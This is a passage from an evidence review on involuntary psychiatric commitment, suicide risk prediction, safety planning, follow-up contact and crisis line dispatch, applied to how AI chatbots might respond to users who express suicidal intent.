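The method assumes that physicians affect later events only by committing or releasing people. If the physicians who release more people are also better at calming them, their patients might do better for that reason, and nobody can test this directly. The county may also be unusual. In 2012 a former psychiatric patient shot several people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, and Emanuel and colleagues think this made physicians there more willing to commit people. In places where physicians commit fewer people, the patients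 whose cases are judgement calls would be more seriously ill and might benefit from a stay.

deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the committed patients may have been sicker to begin with. That would be a good objection to a plain comparison of committed and released patients, but Emanuel and colleagues did not rely on one. They also found that patients' recorded characteristics did not predict which kind of physician they saw. He is on firmer ground in objecting that suicides and overdoses are too rare for a sample of this size.

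A stay might do harm by disrupting patients' work and housing. Commitment reduced earnings in the following quarter by $1,128, or about 19% of what employed patients had been earning. Among people who had not recently used a homeless shelter, it increased shelter use by 1.5 percentage points in the first month. It did not lead more patients into outpatient care. But lost work cannot be the whole explanation, because people held for five days or less had no significant loss of earnings, and the estimated increase in deaths was at least as large for them.

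### Veterans with and without a recent attempt

*Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to look for the patients whom admission helps. The study analysed the records of 196,610 visits by suicidal US veterans to emergency departments and urgent care centres between 2010 and 2015. Physicians admitted the patient in 71.5% of cases. The estimated risk of a suicide attempt over the next 12 months was 11.9% with admission and 12.0% without it.

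This average covers large differences between patients. Among those who had attempted suicide within the past day, admission was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on the diagnosis. Among those who had only thought about suicide, it made no difference on average. The same was true of most patients who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier, although Sahai-Siddiqui (2025) notes in *Does Psychiatric Hospitalization Prevent Suicide Attempts?* that those with depression did benefit. Across the whole sample, the model's estimates associated admission with a lower risk for 28.1% of patients and a higher risk for 24.0%. Ross and colleagues calculated that using their model's predictions to choose patients for admission could reduce attempts by 16% and admissions by 13%.

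The researchers concluded that admission is a reasonable default straight after an attempt. For other suicidal patients, Mendoza quotes them in *Hospitalization Following Suicide Attempt May Benefit Some, but Individualized Approach Needed* as saying that it is "not a justifiable default approach". Their model predicted that admission would raise the risk for 20% to 40% of these other patients and lower it for another 20% to 40%. A person who has told an assistant that they want to die, but has not made an attempt, would usually belong to this group.

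Ross and colleagues had no equivalent of chance assignment to physicians. They adjusted for what was in the health records, but physicians also notice how patients look and how they talk about the future. If physicians tended to admit the patients who worried them most, admission would look less useful than it was. This bias could have hidden a benefit for people with suicidal thoughts alone. It is less likely to explain the benefit found after a recent attempt, because it would have made that benefit look smaller.

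The patients were 90% men, with a median age of 53, so the results may not apply to a teenage girl. Most of their later attempts were presumably not fatal. *Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care*, a Swedish cohort study, gives a figure of about one death per 20 attempts and warns against treating attempts as a substitute for deaths. An intervention that reduces attempts does not necessarily reduce suicides by the same proportion.

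### Feeling forced

Some of the harm may come from coercion itself. Jordan and McNiel (2020) analyzed interviews with 905 psychiatric inpatients, whom researchers contacted every ten weeks for a year after discharge. Two thirds had felt coerced into hospital, and 19% of the whole group attempted suicide during the year. After adjustment for other known risks, the odds of an attempt were 1.29 times as high among those who had felt coerced. That works out to about 20 in every 100 patients who felt coerced attempting suicide, compared with 16 in every 100 others.

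The difference is small, and coercion may not be its cause. Patients who are more hopeless or suspicious of others could be more likely both to feel coerced and to attempt suicide, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this. Still, the link was no weaker in patients who had recently harmed themselves or thought about suicide.

Patients can also feel coerced without being legally committed. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, describes patients who agree to treatment because they expect staff to use force if they refuse. Researchers call this the "coercive shadow". A hospital would record these patients as voluntary, so counting commitments understates how many people feel coerced.

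Coyle, Shaver and Linehan (2018) used a trial of dialectical behaviour therapy to study whether psychiatric crisis services could harm women with borderline personality disorder. The trial randomly assigned women to a therapy, but not to crisis services. The women who used emergency departments and hospitals most may already have been getting worse, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the services from the reason for using them.

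Research on what happens inside hospitals has the same difficulty. *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure*, an article opposing commitment for suicide risk, cites a 15-year comparison of matched patients on locked and open wards. Suicide attempts and running away were more common on the locked wards, which did not seem to prevent suicides any better than the open ones. The article also acknowledges that studies of suicide during compulsory stays conflict, with one finding higher risk among committed patients and another lower risk.

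### Patients who stop telling anyone

Fear of commitment can also affect people who never reach a hospital. Richards and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who had reported no suicidal thoughts at a health care visit and later attempted suicide. Some had kept quiet because they feared the clinician would overreact and take away their freedom to decide. Speaking of Suicide's *Involuntary Hospitalization* (2013), a page for therapists, warns that after a commitment a client may never again feel safe confiding in a mental health professional. In 2017 Dainius Püras, the UN special rapporteur on the right to health, claimed more broadly that involuntary treatment had left many people afraid to seek help at all.

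Interviews can show that some people hide suicidal thoughts for this reason, but not how many. *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment*, which followed 825 inpatients for up to a year after discharge, suggests that coercion does not usually drive patients out of treatment. Those who had felt coerced were no less likely than the others to take their medication and keep using services. But patients who stay in treatment can still lie about suicidal thoughts. The study also included only patients with at least ten weeks of follow-up, so it missed anyone who lost contact with the researchers right after discharge.

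Comparisons of admitted and released patients cannot detect this kind of harm. Everyone in the Allegheny County study had already reached an emergency department, so someone who said nothing for fear of being taken there would not appear in either group. If a stricter policy saved some of the people it caught but led others to keep silent, a study of the people it caught would include the lives saved but miss any deaths among people who kept silent. An AI company would make the same mistake if it judged its alerts only by what happened to the users who triggered them.

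### The case for admitting people

Defenders of admission point out that a suicidal crisis can be short. Emanuel and colleagues cite evidence that most people who kill themselves planned it only very briefly. A few days on a ward keep such a person away from the means they would have used, and the wish to die may pass in that time. This argument is strongest for acute suicidality, since a short stay does little to lower chronic risk.

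A ward can also treat the illness behind the danger. *Beyond risk*, a 2025 article that is mostly sceptical about admission, accepts that it is still useful in acute psychosis, when a patient may need medication and close supervision that are hard to arrange at home. A man who believes he must die to save his family is unlikely to follow a safety plan. Severe depression may also call for hospital, particularly if the patient has stopped eating or cannot take part in outpatient care. Ross and colleagues found a benefit for depressed patients up to a week after an attempt, which supports this. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which lithium, antipsychotics and antidepressants greatly reduced mortality, but many patients can take these drugs outside hospital.

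If admission prevents many suicides, closing psychiatric beds should increase the number of suicides. *Psychiatric inpatient bed capacity and suicide mortality in Sweden*, a 2026 study, describes mixed results from earlier research. A Danish study and a Swedish one found that suicide mortality rose as the large psychiatric hospitals emptied, but two Finnish studies found no such rise. In Hong Kong, suicide rates had no overall relationship with the number of beds between 1999 and 2015. Countries also changed their outpatient care over the same decades, so it is hard to attribute any of these results to beds.

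Some survivors are grateful that somebody sent them to hospital against their will, and say they would otherwise be dead. Other former patients describe the same experience as a trauma that made them more suicidal. Both may be right, but neither can know what would have happened without the admission. Researchers also cannot interview the people who died, whether a physician had admitted them or let them go.

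### A bed the patient can ask for

Some hospitals offer admission without coercion through brief admission by self-referral, in which patients decide for themselves when to come in. Westling, Daukantaitė and colleagues tested a version of this in the Swedish region of Skåne (*Effect of Brief Admission to Hospital by Self-referral for Individuals Who Self-harm*, 2019).

Before any crisis, the patient, their outpatient clinician and a member of the ward staff negotiate a written contract. It sets out what the patient wants from a stay, how staff should approach them and what helps them calm down. The patient can then come to the ward for up to three nights at a time, three times a month, without persuading a physician. They bring their own medication, can talk with staff once or twice a day, and remain responsible for their own safety. They do not see the ward physician or change treatment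 during the stay.

Self-harm usually prolongs a stay on an ordinary ward, but in brief admission it leads to discharge after a conversation about what went wrong. Patients therefore do not have to get worse to obtain or keep a bed, which addresses much of the concern that admission rewards crises.

The trial included 125 adults who repeatedly harmed themselves or became suicidal and had at least three features of borderline personality disorder. All had recently spent at least a week in hospital or made three emergency visits. Half received access to brief admission on top of their usual care, and the other half had usual care alone. Over a year, average days in hospital per six months fell from 60 to 30 in the brief admission group and from 52 to 29 in the control group. Access to brief admission did not significantly reduce hospital use compared with usual care alone.

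Days of compulsory admission fell significantly only in the group with brief admission, from about 15 to 7. But that group started with more days, and the fall was not significantly larger than in the control group. Patients joined the trial at a very bad time in their lives, so many would probably have needed less hospital care a year later anyway. The psychiatrists treating the control group also knew about the method and may have used parts of it.

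The trial was small, but its safety results were reassuring. Nine patients had a total of 21 adverse events during their stays, and about half of these were minor acts without suicidal intent. Three people in the trial died by suicide, but none had access to the beds, because two were in the control group and one had not yet negotiated a contract. Only 49 participants gave complete information about suicide attempts, too few to show whether the approach prevents them.

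Skåne adapted the scheme for adolescents aged 13 and over in 2018, according to *Healthcare Professionals’ Experiences of Brief Admission by Self-Referral for Adolescents with Self-Harm* (Lindkvist, Landgren and colleagues, 2025). The evidence for young people is limited. *Effects of interventions for self-harm in children and adolescents*, a 2025 review, found one trial of a simpler arrangement, in which adolescents who had attempted suicide left hospital with a green card that let them return on demand. Within a year, 6% of those with a card and 12% of those without one made another attempt, but the difference was not statistically significant.

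Brief admission lets chronically suicidal patients go to hospital on a bad night without anyone else raising an alarm, but it takes a good deal of preparation. The Swedish trial excluded people who had unstable housing or no regular contact with an outpatient clinic, and patients could not use the beds until their contract was in place. Someone who has told only a chatbot that they want to die has nobody to negotiate a contract with.

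## Risk scores and suicide-prevention protocols

Emergency departments and clinics often see suicidal patients they have never seen before, and many have a protocol for this. In some protocols, staff score each patient's risk and use the score to decide whom to admit, treat or send home. In others, they give every suicidal patient the same few kinds of help, such as a safety plan and a phone call some days later. A demand that chatbots follow "a suicide protocol" could mean either, and the evidence is considerably better for giving everyone this help than for scoring risk.

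### Fifty years of trying to predict suicide

Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years. These contained 3,428 estimates of how well some characteristic predicted later suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over time. In a summary for psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro explained that random guessing would be right about 50% of the time and that no known risk factor, including hopelessness, substance abuse, psychosis and earlier self-injury, does much better than 60%. Past attempts and self-injury may still be among the most reliable indicators, as Saltz and Leibowicz wrote, but only in comparison with other weak ones.

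These studies tell us less about suicide risk over the next few hours than over the next few years, because they followed people for almost ten years on average. Nearly all of them also tested one risk factor at a time. A therapist who learns that a patient has stopped working and given away her cat is weighing several recent facts at once. The studies hardly tested that kind of judgement, so they are stronger evidence against checklists than against it.

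Franklin and Ribeiro thought that computers might succeed by combining hundreds of factors, and cited early algorithms with an accuracy of around 90%. Two years later, *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models from 17 studies, with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most models, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

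Both results can be true because suicide is rare, like the disease in OpenAI's comparison. A model may rank people by risk quite well, placing most of those who will die by suicide near the top, and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

### What machine learning changed

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and about 249,000 suicides or episodes of self-harm. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the algorithms flagged 45% to 82% of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and correctly did not flag 91% to 95% of the others. The positive predictive value, or share of alarms followed by suicide or self-harm, was between 6% and 17%. The reviewers concluded that the algorithms were no better than the old paper scales, and too inaccurate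 for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

Some of the studies had looked far more impressive. Edgcomb and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm on 600 children treated in emergency departments, and 90% of its alarms were right. But they had assembled a sample in which 47% of the children had harmed themselves. Working equally well in a group where one child in 100 was going to self-harm, the algorithm would be right in fewer than 10% of its alarms.

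Spittal and colleagues make the same point with a hypothetical algorithm slightly better than most real ones. If it predicted suicide within a year in the general population, 0.1% of its alarms would be correct. Among people who had visited a hospital for self-harm, 17% would be correct for suicide in the following year, and 66% for another episode of self-harm. The algorithm is equally good in all three cases, and the percentages differ only because some of these events are more common than others.

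More computing power has not removed the problem. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a 2023 study of American health records, compared elaborate models with a simple one for predicting suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit. Among the 1% of visits with the highest scores, 11.1% of the elaborate model's alarms were correct, against 10.4% of the simple one's. One correct alarm in nine is useful to a clinic, but at that threshold the elaborate model missed more than 80% of the attempts.

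Asking patients questions may help more. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* combined emergency patients' health records with their answers to a survey. The models could identify two thirds of those who attempted suicide within a month, and about 30% of the alarms were correct. That percentage is far higher than in the general population, mainly because attempts were so common in this group. Patients who triggered an alarm were only somewhat more than twice as likely to attempt suicide as the average patient in the study.

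*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is a more hopeful review. The reviewers found five models that performed well on new patients, and they attribute much of the field's poor record to bad methods. Of the 167 models they reviewed, researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients and published only 28 in a form others could use. Most of the studies had serious flaws, including samples that were too small. The reviewers may be right about the methods, but all of these models rely on information about identified patients, usually from medical records, and an AI assistant does not normally have that information.

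An assistant hears from some people whom the records miss. Fewer than half of Americans who die by suicide have a previously identified mental health condition, and only a third see a mental health specialist in the year before their death. Even a specialist may not know that a patient is suicidal, as happened with the therapist of the young woman in NPR's account. Detection by a chatbot could therefore reach people whom no hospital algorithm would flag, but it may not predict their behaviour any better.

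### England's rule against risk scores

NICE (2022), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, decided that prediction was too poor to guide care after self-harm. It tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for either purpose.

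In April 2025, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* extended this approach to all mental health practitioners in England, including private ones. It calls the continued use of fixed risk categories "unacceptable". A clinician who follows it cannot use the Veterans Affairs table to decide who goes to hospital.

One reason NHS England gives is that suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. Another is that four out of five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last appointment. This "low-risk paradox" is a weaker argument than it sounds, because it can arise even when the ratings are informative. Suppose a clinic rates 95 of every 100 patients as low risk, and the other five are in fact five times as likely to die by suicide. About 79% of the deaths would still occur among the low-risk patients, because there are so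 many of them. Even so, the rating would not justify giving those 95 patients no care, which is what the guidance is chiefly meant to prevent.

Instead of assigning a score, practitioners are to write a "formulation" with the patient, describing what currently makes it hard to stay safe, what increases the danger and what reduces it. For example, a patient might be more likely to act on suicidal thoughts when he drinks and less likely when he has talked to his brother. Practitioners can ask about thoughts and plans, but only as part of a wider conversation. NHS England discourages asking "Can you keep yourself safe?", a closed question that places too much responsibility on the patient. The Veterans Affairs ratings and some chatbots' safety checks depend heavily on the answer to a very similar question.

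When there is an immediate risk to life, NHS England still expects practitioners to share information, even without consent, and accepts that they may have to call the emergency services or arrange admission. It asks them to explain admission sensitively, because fear of hospital often stops people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Otherwise, adults decide whether to involve relatives or friends, while practitioners involve a child's family by default unless that would put the child in danger.

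Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, think England has gone too far in restricting these tools. They argue that clinicians have to ration care, and without a tool they will do it by private judgement, which is harder to check. Modern tools can also give a probability instead of a category. For example, OxSATS uses 11 pieces of information to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after a hospital visit for self-harm, and its developers tested it on records from Sweden. Seyedsalehi and colleagues add that the evidence review behind NICE's rule included only two studies.

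Fazel led the development of OxSATS, so he has an interest in the outcome. He and Seyedsalehi concede that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves what happens to patients. Without such a trial, neither NICE nor its critics can show whether patients do better or worse with a good model.

### A week of flagged conversations

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. NPR used OpenAI's figure of 0.15% to estimate that 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. For illustration, we can assume that one in 1,000 of them will attempt suicide within days. OpenAI has published no such rate, and the real one could be much higher or lower.

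There would then be 1,350 people about to make an attempt and 1,348,650 who were not. A detector with 80% sensitivity would catch 80% of the first group, or 1,080 people, and miss the other 270. With 90% specificity, it would correctly raise no alarm for 90% of the second group, but it would raise false alarms for the remaining 134,865 people. About 0.8% of the 135,945 alarms, or one in 126, would be correct.

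A detector of this kind flags 80% of people who will make an attempt and 10% of those who won't, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attempt by eight. If the odds were 1:999 before the alarm, they are 8:999 after it. Whether the new odds are high enough to act on depends almost entirely on the starting odds.

| Users who will make an attempt within days | Attempts caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value | False alarms for each correct one |
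|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 108 | 134,987 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,080 | 134,865 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,800 | 133,650 | 7.5% | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 108,000 | 121,500 | 47% | 1.1 |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the first row and the third, because at low base rates that number depends on the detector's specificity and how many people it monitors.

The imaginary detector's factor of eight is typical of real algorithms. The ones that Spittal and colleagues reviewed were between 6.5 and 9.9 times as likely to flag someone who went on to harm themselves or die as someone who did not. Those algorithms used medical records, and most predicted outcomes over months or a year. Predicting the next few days from a conversation could be easier or harder.

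A company could add human review as a second check, as OpenAI does before it alerts a trusted contact. If the reviewers were as accurate as the detector, and their mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, false alarms would fall to about 13,500 and the positive predictive value would rise to 6%. The two checks together would catch 864 of the 1,350 people and miss 486. In practice the review would help less, because the reviewers would read the same conversation and many of the same things would mislead them.

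The other way to improve the figures is to raise alarms about fewer people. Attempts within days may be very rare among everyone who types "I want to die", but they must be far more common among people who, like the young man at three in the morning, write that they have made preparations and will act tonight. They are perhaps common enough in that group to match the last row of the table. An alarm limited to such statements would wrongly flag the woman with the Sunday messages much less often. But it would miss people who never state a plan, and NHS England warns that many people who act on suicidal impulses had no intention of doing so even minutes earlier.

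### When a low hit rate is good enough

Doctors often act on small probabilities, so a positive predictive value of 0.8% does not by itself rule out acting on a flag. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low value may not matter if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. The decision depends on how the good done by one correct alarm compares with the harm done by all the false alarms that come with it.

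If a correct alarm does 20 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, alarms are worthwhile once more than one in 21 is right. The detector above reaches that point when about one in 160 of the users it monitors will attempt suicide. The required base rate falls to one in 8,000 if the response is so mild that the ratio is 1,000 to one, and rises to about one in 17 if the response is so harsh that the ratio is only two to one. People will disagree about these ratios. A parent, for example, might gladly accept 125 needless calls to families like hers for one that came in time.

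Eric Ross, who led the study of veterans admitted to hospital, has also examined whether gentler interventions are worth their cost. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) modelled American primary care doctors using a prediction tool to decide which patients to offer extra help. They counted an intervention as good value if it cost no more than $150,000 for each extra year of life in full health. A safety plan with follow-up calls, at $96 a year, would meet that standard if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year. For cognitive behavioural therapy, at $1,088, the figure would have to be at least 1.7%.

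By that standard, even the chatbot detector could justify a follow-up call, though the benefit would be modest. In the trials Ross and colleagues drew on, follow-up contact reduced attempts by about 17%. If it worked equally well for ChatGPT users within those few days, contacting all 135,945 flagged people would prevent about 184 attempts, or one for every 740 people contacted. In the modelled doctors' surgeries, a tool that predicted a quarter of attempts and wrongly flagged 5% of other patients would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 per 100,000 people a year to 14.8 if flagged patients received follow-up calls, or to 13.7 if they received therapy.

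In the model, a false alarm costs money and takes some of the patient's time, but does no other harm. That assumption is reasonable for a phone call from a nurse but not for a visit from the police. Suppose that one in ten of the 134,865 false alarms led to an involuntary hospital stay. Emanuel and colleagues estimated about one extra death for every hundred stays among patients whose cases were judgement calls. At that rate, the stays would cause about 135 deaths, with a margin of error from 27 to 243. Ross and colleagues put the share of attempts that are fatal at 8.8%, so the 1,080 correct alarms could save at most 95 lives.

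This comparison is crude because Emanuel and colleagues studied people who were already in an emergency department, and physicians might release most of the users a chatbot had wrongly flagged. But at these odds, nobody could justify a forced response by the lives it might save alone, because the false alarms might cause as many deaths. Alerting a sister is much gentler, provided she calls the user before calling anyone else.

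### Safety plans and follow-up calls

Helpful steps avoid most of this problem because staff can offer them to every suicidal patient without predicting who will act. Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone treated in hospital for self-harm receive an assessment of their needs, treatment for whatever is making things worse, and proven aftercare.

The commonest step is the safety plan devised by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown. The patient and a clinician write it together, in an order that starts with what the patient can do alone:

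1. the warning signs that a crisis is coming
2. ways of coping that have worked before
3. people and places that offer distraction
4. friends or relatives to ask for help
5. professionals and crisis lines to contact
6. ways of making the surroundings safer

Stanley and colleagues tested the plan in 2018 with 1,640 suicidal patients at nine Veterans Affairs emergency departments. Five departments gave patients a safety plan and then telephoned them at least twice, starting within three days, to ask about their safety, revise the plan and help them get to an appointment. The other four gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the patients who received plans and calls attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The first group was also about twice as likely to attend an outpatient mental health appointment.

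That is a reduction of nearly half in suicidal behaviour, after an intervention that took perhaps half an hour and a few phone calls. But neither patients nor hospitals were assigned at random, so the departments may have differed in other ways. The study also cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. In 2021, Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of safety planning and similar interventions. They also found fewer suicide attempts, by around 43%, but no reduction in suicidal thoughts, the same pattern as in Linehan's first trial of DBT.

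ED-SAFE, a study in eight American emergency departments that Miller and colleagues published in 2017, directly compared screening patients for suicide risk with screening them and providing further help. It enrolled 1,376 people with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, in three successive phases. The departments first gave their usual care, then began screening every patient for suicide risk. In the last phase they added a further assessment, a safety plan to fill in, and up to seven telephone calls over the following year, with calls to a relative or friend if the patient agreed.

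Screening alone made no meaningful difference to how many patients attempted suicide. Over the following year, 22.9% of patients in the first phase made an attempt, compared with 21.5% in the screening phase and 18.3% in the phase with extra help, which included calls. The departments had become better at noticing suicidal patients, but patients benefited only when they were given the extra help. This study was not randomised either, so other changes between phases may have contributed to the difference.

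### Letters, postcards and texts

Hospitals can take an even simpler step by sending letters to former patients. In San Francisco, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom followed 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or suicidality and had then refused further treatment. They randomly assigned half to receive a short letter at least four times a year for five years. In the letters, the hospital said that it hoped the person was well and that it would be glad to hear from them, and it asked for nothing. Motto and Bostrom reported in 2001 that significantly fewer people in the letter group died by suicide in the first two years. The difference then shrank and eventually disappeared.

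Later trials have been less consistent. Carter and colleagues (2005) sent eight postcards over a year to people whom an Australian hospital had treated for self-poisoning. The share who poisoned themselves again was only slightly lower with postcards (15.1%) than without (17.3%), but the postcard group had about half as many repeat episodes in total. In New Zealand, Beautrais and colleagues (2010) sent six postcards and found no effect after adjusting for how often patients had harmed themselves before.

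Text messages are the nearest equivalent to what a chatbot could send. Comtois and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 658 suicidal American soldiers and Marines to usual care with or without 11 caring texts over a year. The texts had no significant effect on the main outcomes, current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to hospitalization or evacuation. On a secondary measure, 9% of those who received the texts attempted suicide, compared with 15% of the others. Because the trial found no significant effect on its main outcomes, this secondary result justifies little beyond another trial.

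The evidence favours keeping in touch, but the effect is small. The 17% reduction that Ross and colleagues used comes from a pooled analysis of nine randomised trials, six of postcards or telephone calls and three of home visits by nurses. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 29%. Very few trials have been large enough to measure deaths. One exception, by Fleischmann and colleagues (2008), gave people in five low- and middle-income countries an hour of information after a suicide attempt, then nine calls or visits over 18 months. Suicides fell from 2.2% to 0.2%, a remarkable result that would need repeating elsewhere before anyone relied on it.

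A gentle offer of help can also fail to reduce self-harm, or even increase it. Simon and colleagues (2022) ran the largest trial of this kind, with 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. They offered one group regular contact with a care manager and another an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, with some support from a coach. A third group had usual care. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the patients in usual care harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 3.3% of those offered a care manager and 3.9% of those offered the online course.

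The increase with the online course was statistically significant. Fewer than half of the patients took up either offer, and nobody knows why the course would have done harm. The finding casts doubt on the assumption that a chatbot can do no damage by offering coping skills to people who say they want to die.

### Zero Suicide

Some health systems have tried to combine all these steps through Zero Suicide, an American programme that treats every suicide among a system's patients as preventable. Leaders commit to the goal and train all staff. Clinicians screen every patient, make safety plans, treat suicidal thoughts directly and follow patients closely when they move between services. The programme includes protocols in both senses, since screening usually leads to some kind of rating.

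The programme grew out of work at Henry Ford Health in Michigan, which redesigned its care for depression in 2001. The suicide rate among its mental health patients fell from about 89 per 100,000 a year to an average of 22 over the next four years, and in 2009 the system recorded no suicides among these patients. Those figures made the programme famous, but they come from one organisation with no comparison group and few deaths in any year. When a health system starts from an unusually bad year, its suicide rate will probably fall even if its care doesn't change.

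Results from wider studies are more mixed. Ahmedani and colleagues (2025) examined six large American health systems and found that suicide attempts fell in some, but not all, after the programme began. It is hard to run a randomised trial of an entire organisation's culture. It is also unclear which component is responsible for any reduction, so a company that copied only the screening might see no benefit, since screening made no difference in ED-SAFE.

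### Which steps an assistant could take

An assistant could help someone write most of a safety plan. It can ask about warning signs and past ways of coping while they are fresh in the person's mind, save the plan, and bring it up the next time the person is in trouble. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988", the American crisis line, is not a safety plan. The woman with the Sunday messages already has a plan from her therapist, so an assistant would do better to ask whether she has tried its first steps than to give her a crisis line number.

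They also raise the possibility that assistants could act as "gatekeepers". In a common gatekeeper training called Question, Persuade, Refer, ordinary people such as teachers learn to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and tell them where to find it. None of this requires a professional qualification or a risk score, and an assistant is available at any hour.

Other steps need a person. A friend can agree to be on the plan, come over for the evening, or look after something the user wants out of the house, while an assistant can only suggest asking a friend. Clinic staff have to answer the phone and find an appointment. Someone who can talk to the user first and be held responsible should also decide whether to override the user's wishes because their life is in immediate danger.

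An assistant could easily send a follow-up message the next morning to ask how someone is, but it may not have the same effect as Motto's letters. Those came from a hospital where people had known the patient, and they may have helped partly because the patient knew that a person had remembered them. People might find the same words from a program comforting or empty.

Trials could answer that, and a company with more than a million suicidal users a week would have no trouble finding enough who consent. Measuring the result would be harder. Stanley and Miller and their colleagues could learn of later attempts from medical records or by telephoning patients, but the company cannot tell whether a user who stops writing has recovered, changed to another chatbot or died.

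## Crisis lines that send help without consent

Crisis line counsellors are the closest human comparison for an AI assistant. They listen to suicidal strangers all day, usually with no medical record and sometimes without a name. If a caller in danger refuses help, they have to decide during the conversation whether to send someone anyway. Crisis lines also have trouble finding out what happened to callers afterwards.

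The main American service is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 local centres that people can reach by phone, text or online chat. Vibrant Emotional Health, a nonprofit, runs it with federal funding. People contacted it more than 23 million times in the four years after the 988 number opened in July 2022, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026).

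### From the first question to a dispatch

Under the 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must ask everyone about suicide. A supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, gives them two questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words, but they should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat, in case an attempt is already under way.

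If the caller has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor goes on to assess desire, intent, capability and buffers. Desire includes hopelessness and psychological pain as well as the wish to die. Intent covers whether the caller has a plan, has made preparations and intends to act soon. Capability covers whatever makes acting easier, such as having the means at hand or being drunk. Buffers are things that hold a person back, such as friends or reasons for living.

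According to the theory behind this assessment, a person is at imminent risk only if they have a strong desire to die and both the intent and the capability to act on it. The theory is plausible, but when Gould, Lake and colleagues described it in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), they knew of no study that had tested whether these factors identify people in immediate danger.

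Most suicidal callers need no more than a conversation, a safety plan and perhaps a follow-up call. A caller is at imminent risk if the counsellor believes the caller is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves very soon unless someone acts. Even then, the counsellor first looks for a step the caller will agree to, such as putting the means of suicide out of reach, having a friend come over, or going to hospital.

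The counsellor must request emergency services, with or without the caller's consent, if the caller still can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or if an attempt is in progress. The policy describes this as a last resort. A supervisor must be available at all hours to advise. After requesting help, the centre checks that responders reached the person. Staff also review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, to see whether something less intrusive could have worked.

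When a caller says "I want to die", a 988 counsellor asks more questions. If the woman with the Sunday messages rang on an ordinary Sunday, she would say yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, but the counsellor would find no intent and would probably go through her safety plan with her. The young man who means to kill himself before dawn would get several chances to accept help before anyone called the police.

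### How many calls end in a dispatch

The best figures on consent are in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal* by Vibrant's director of research (Drapeau, 2024). They cover 1,968,317 calls that participating centres answered in the four financial years to September 2023.

| Outcome | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with consent | 16,779 | 0.85% |
| Emergency services sent without consent | 16,402 | 0.83% |
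| Emergency services sent but unable to find the person, consent unclear | 5,578 | 0.28% |
| All dispatches | 38,759 | 2.0% |

About one call in 120 therefore led to a dispatch without consent. The centres took part voluntarily, and their record-keeping varied. Around 90 reported at the start, but only 20 still did at the end.

Newer figures from the states are similar, although they don't separate dispatches by consent. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025), a survey of state mental health agencies, covers 988 and other crisis lines in 2024. On average, the states reported that police responded to 1.4% of contacts and ambulances to 1.2%, and that centres transferred 1.6% to 911. A contact may count in more than one category.

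The percentages are low partly because many callers are not suicidal. Gould and colleagues put the suicidal share at about a quarter. If that is still right, and nearly all dispatches concern suicidal people, about one suicidal caller in 30 has emergency services sent without consent. At the same rate, the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week implied by OpenAI's 2025 estimate would receive about 40,000 such visits a week. Drapeau's centres recorded fewer than half that many over four years.

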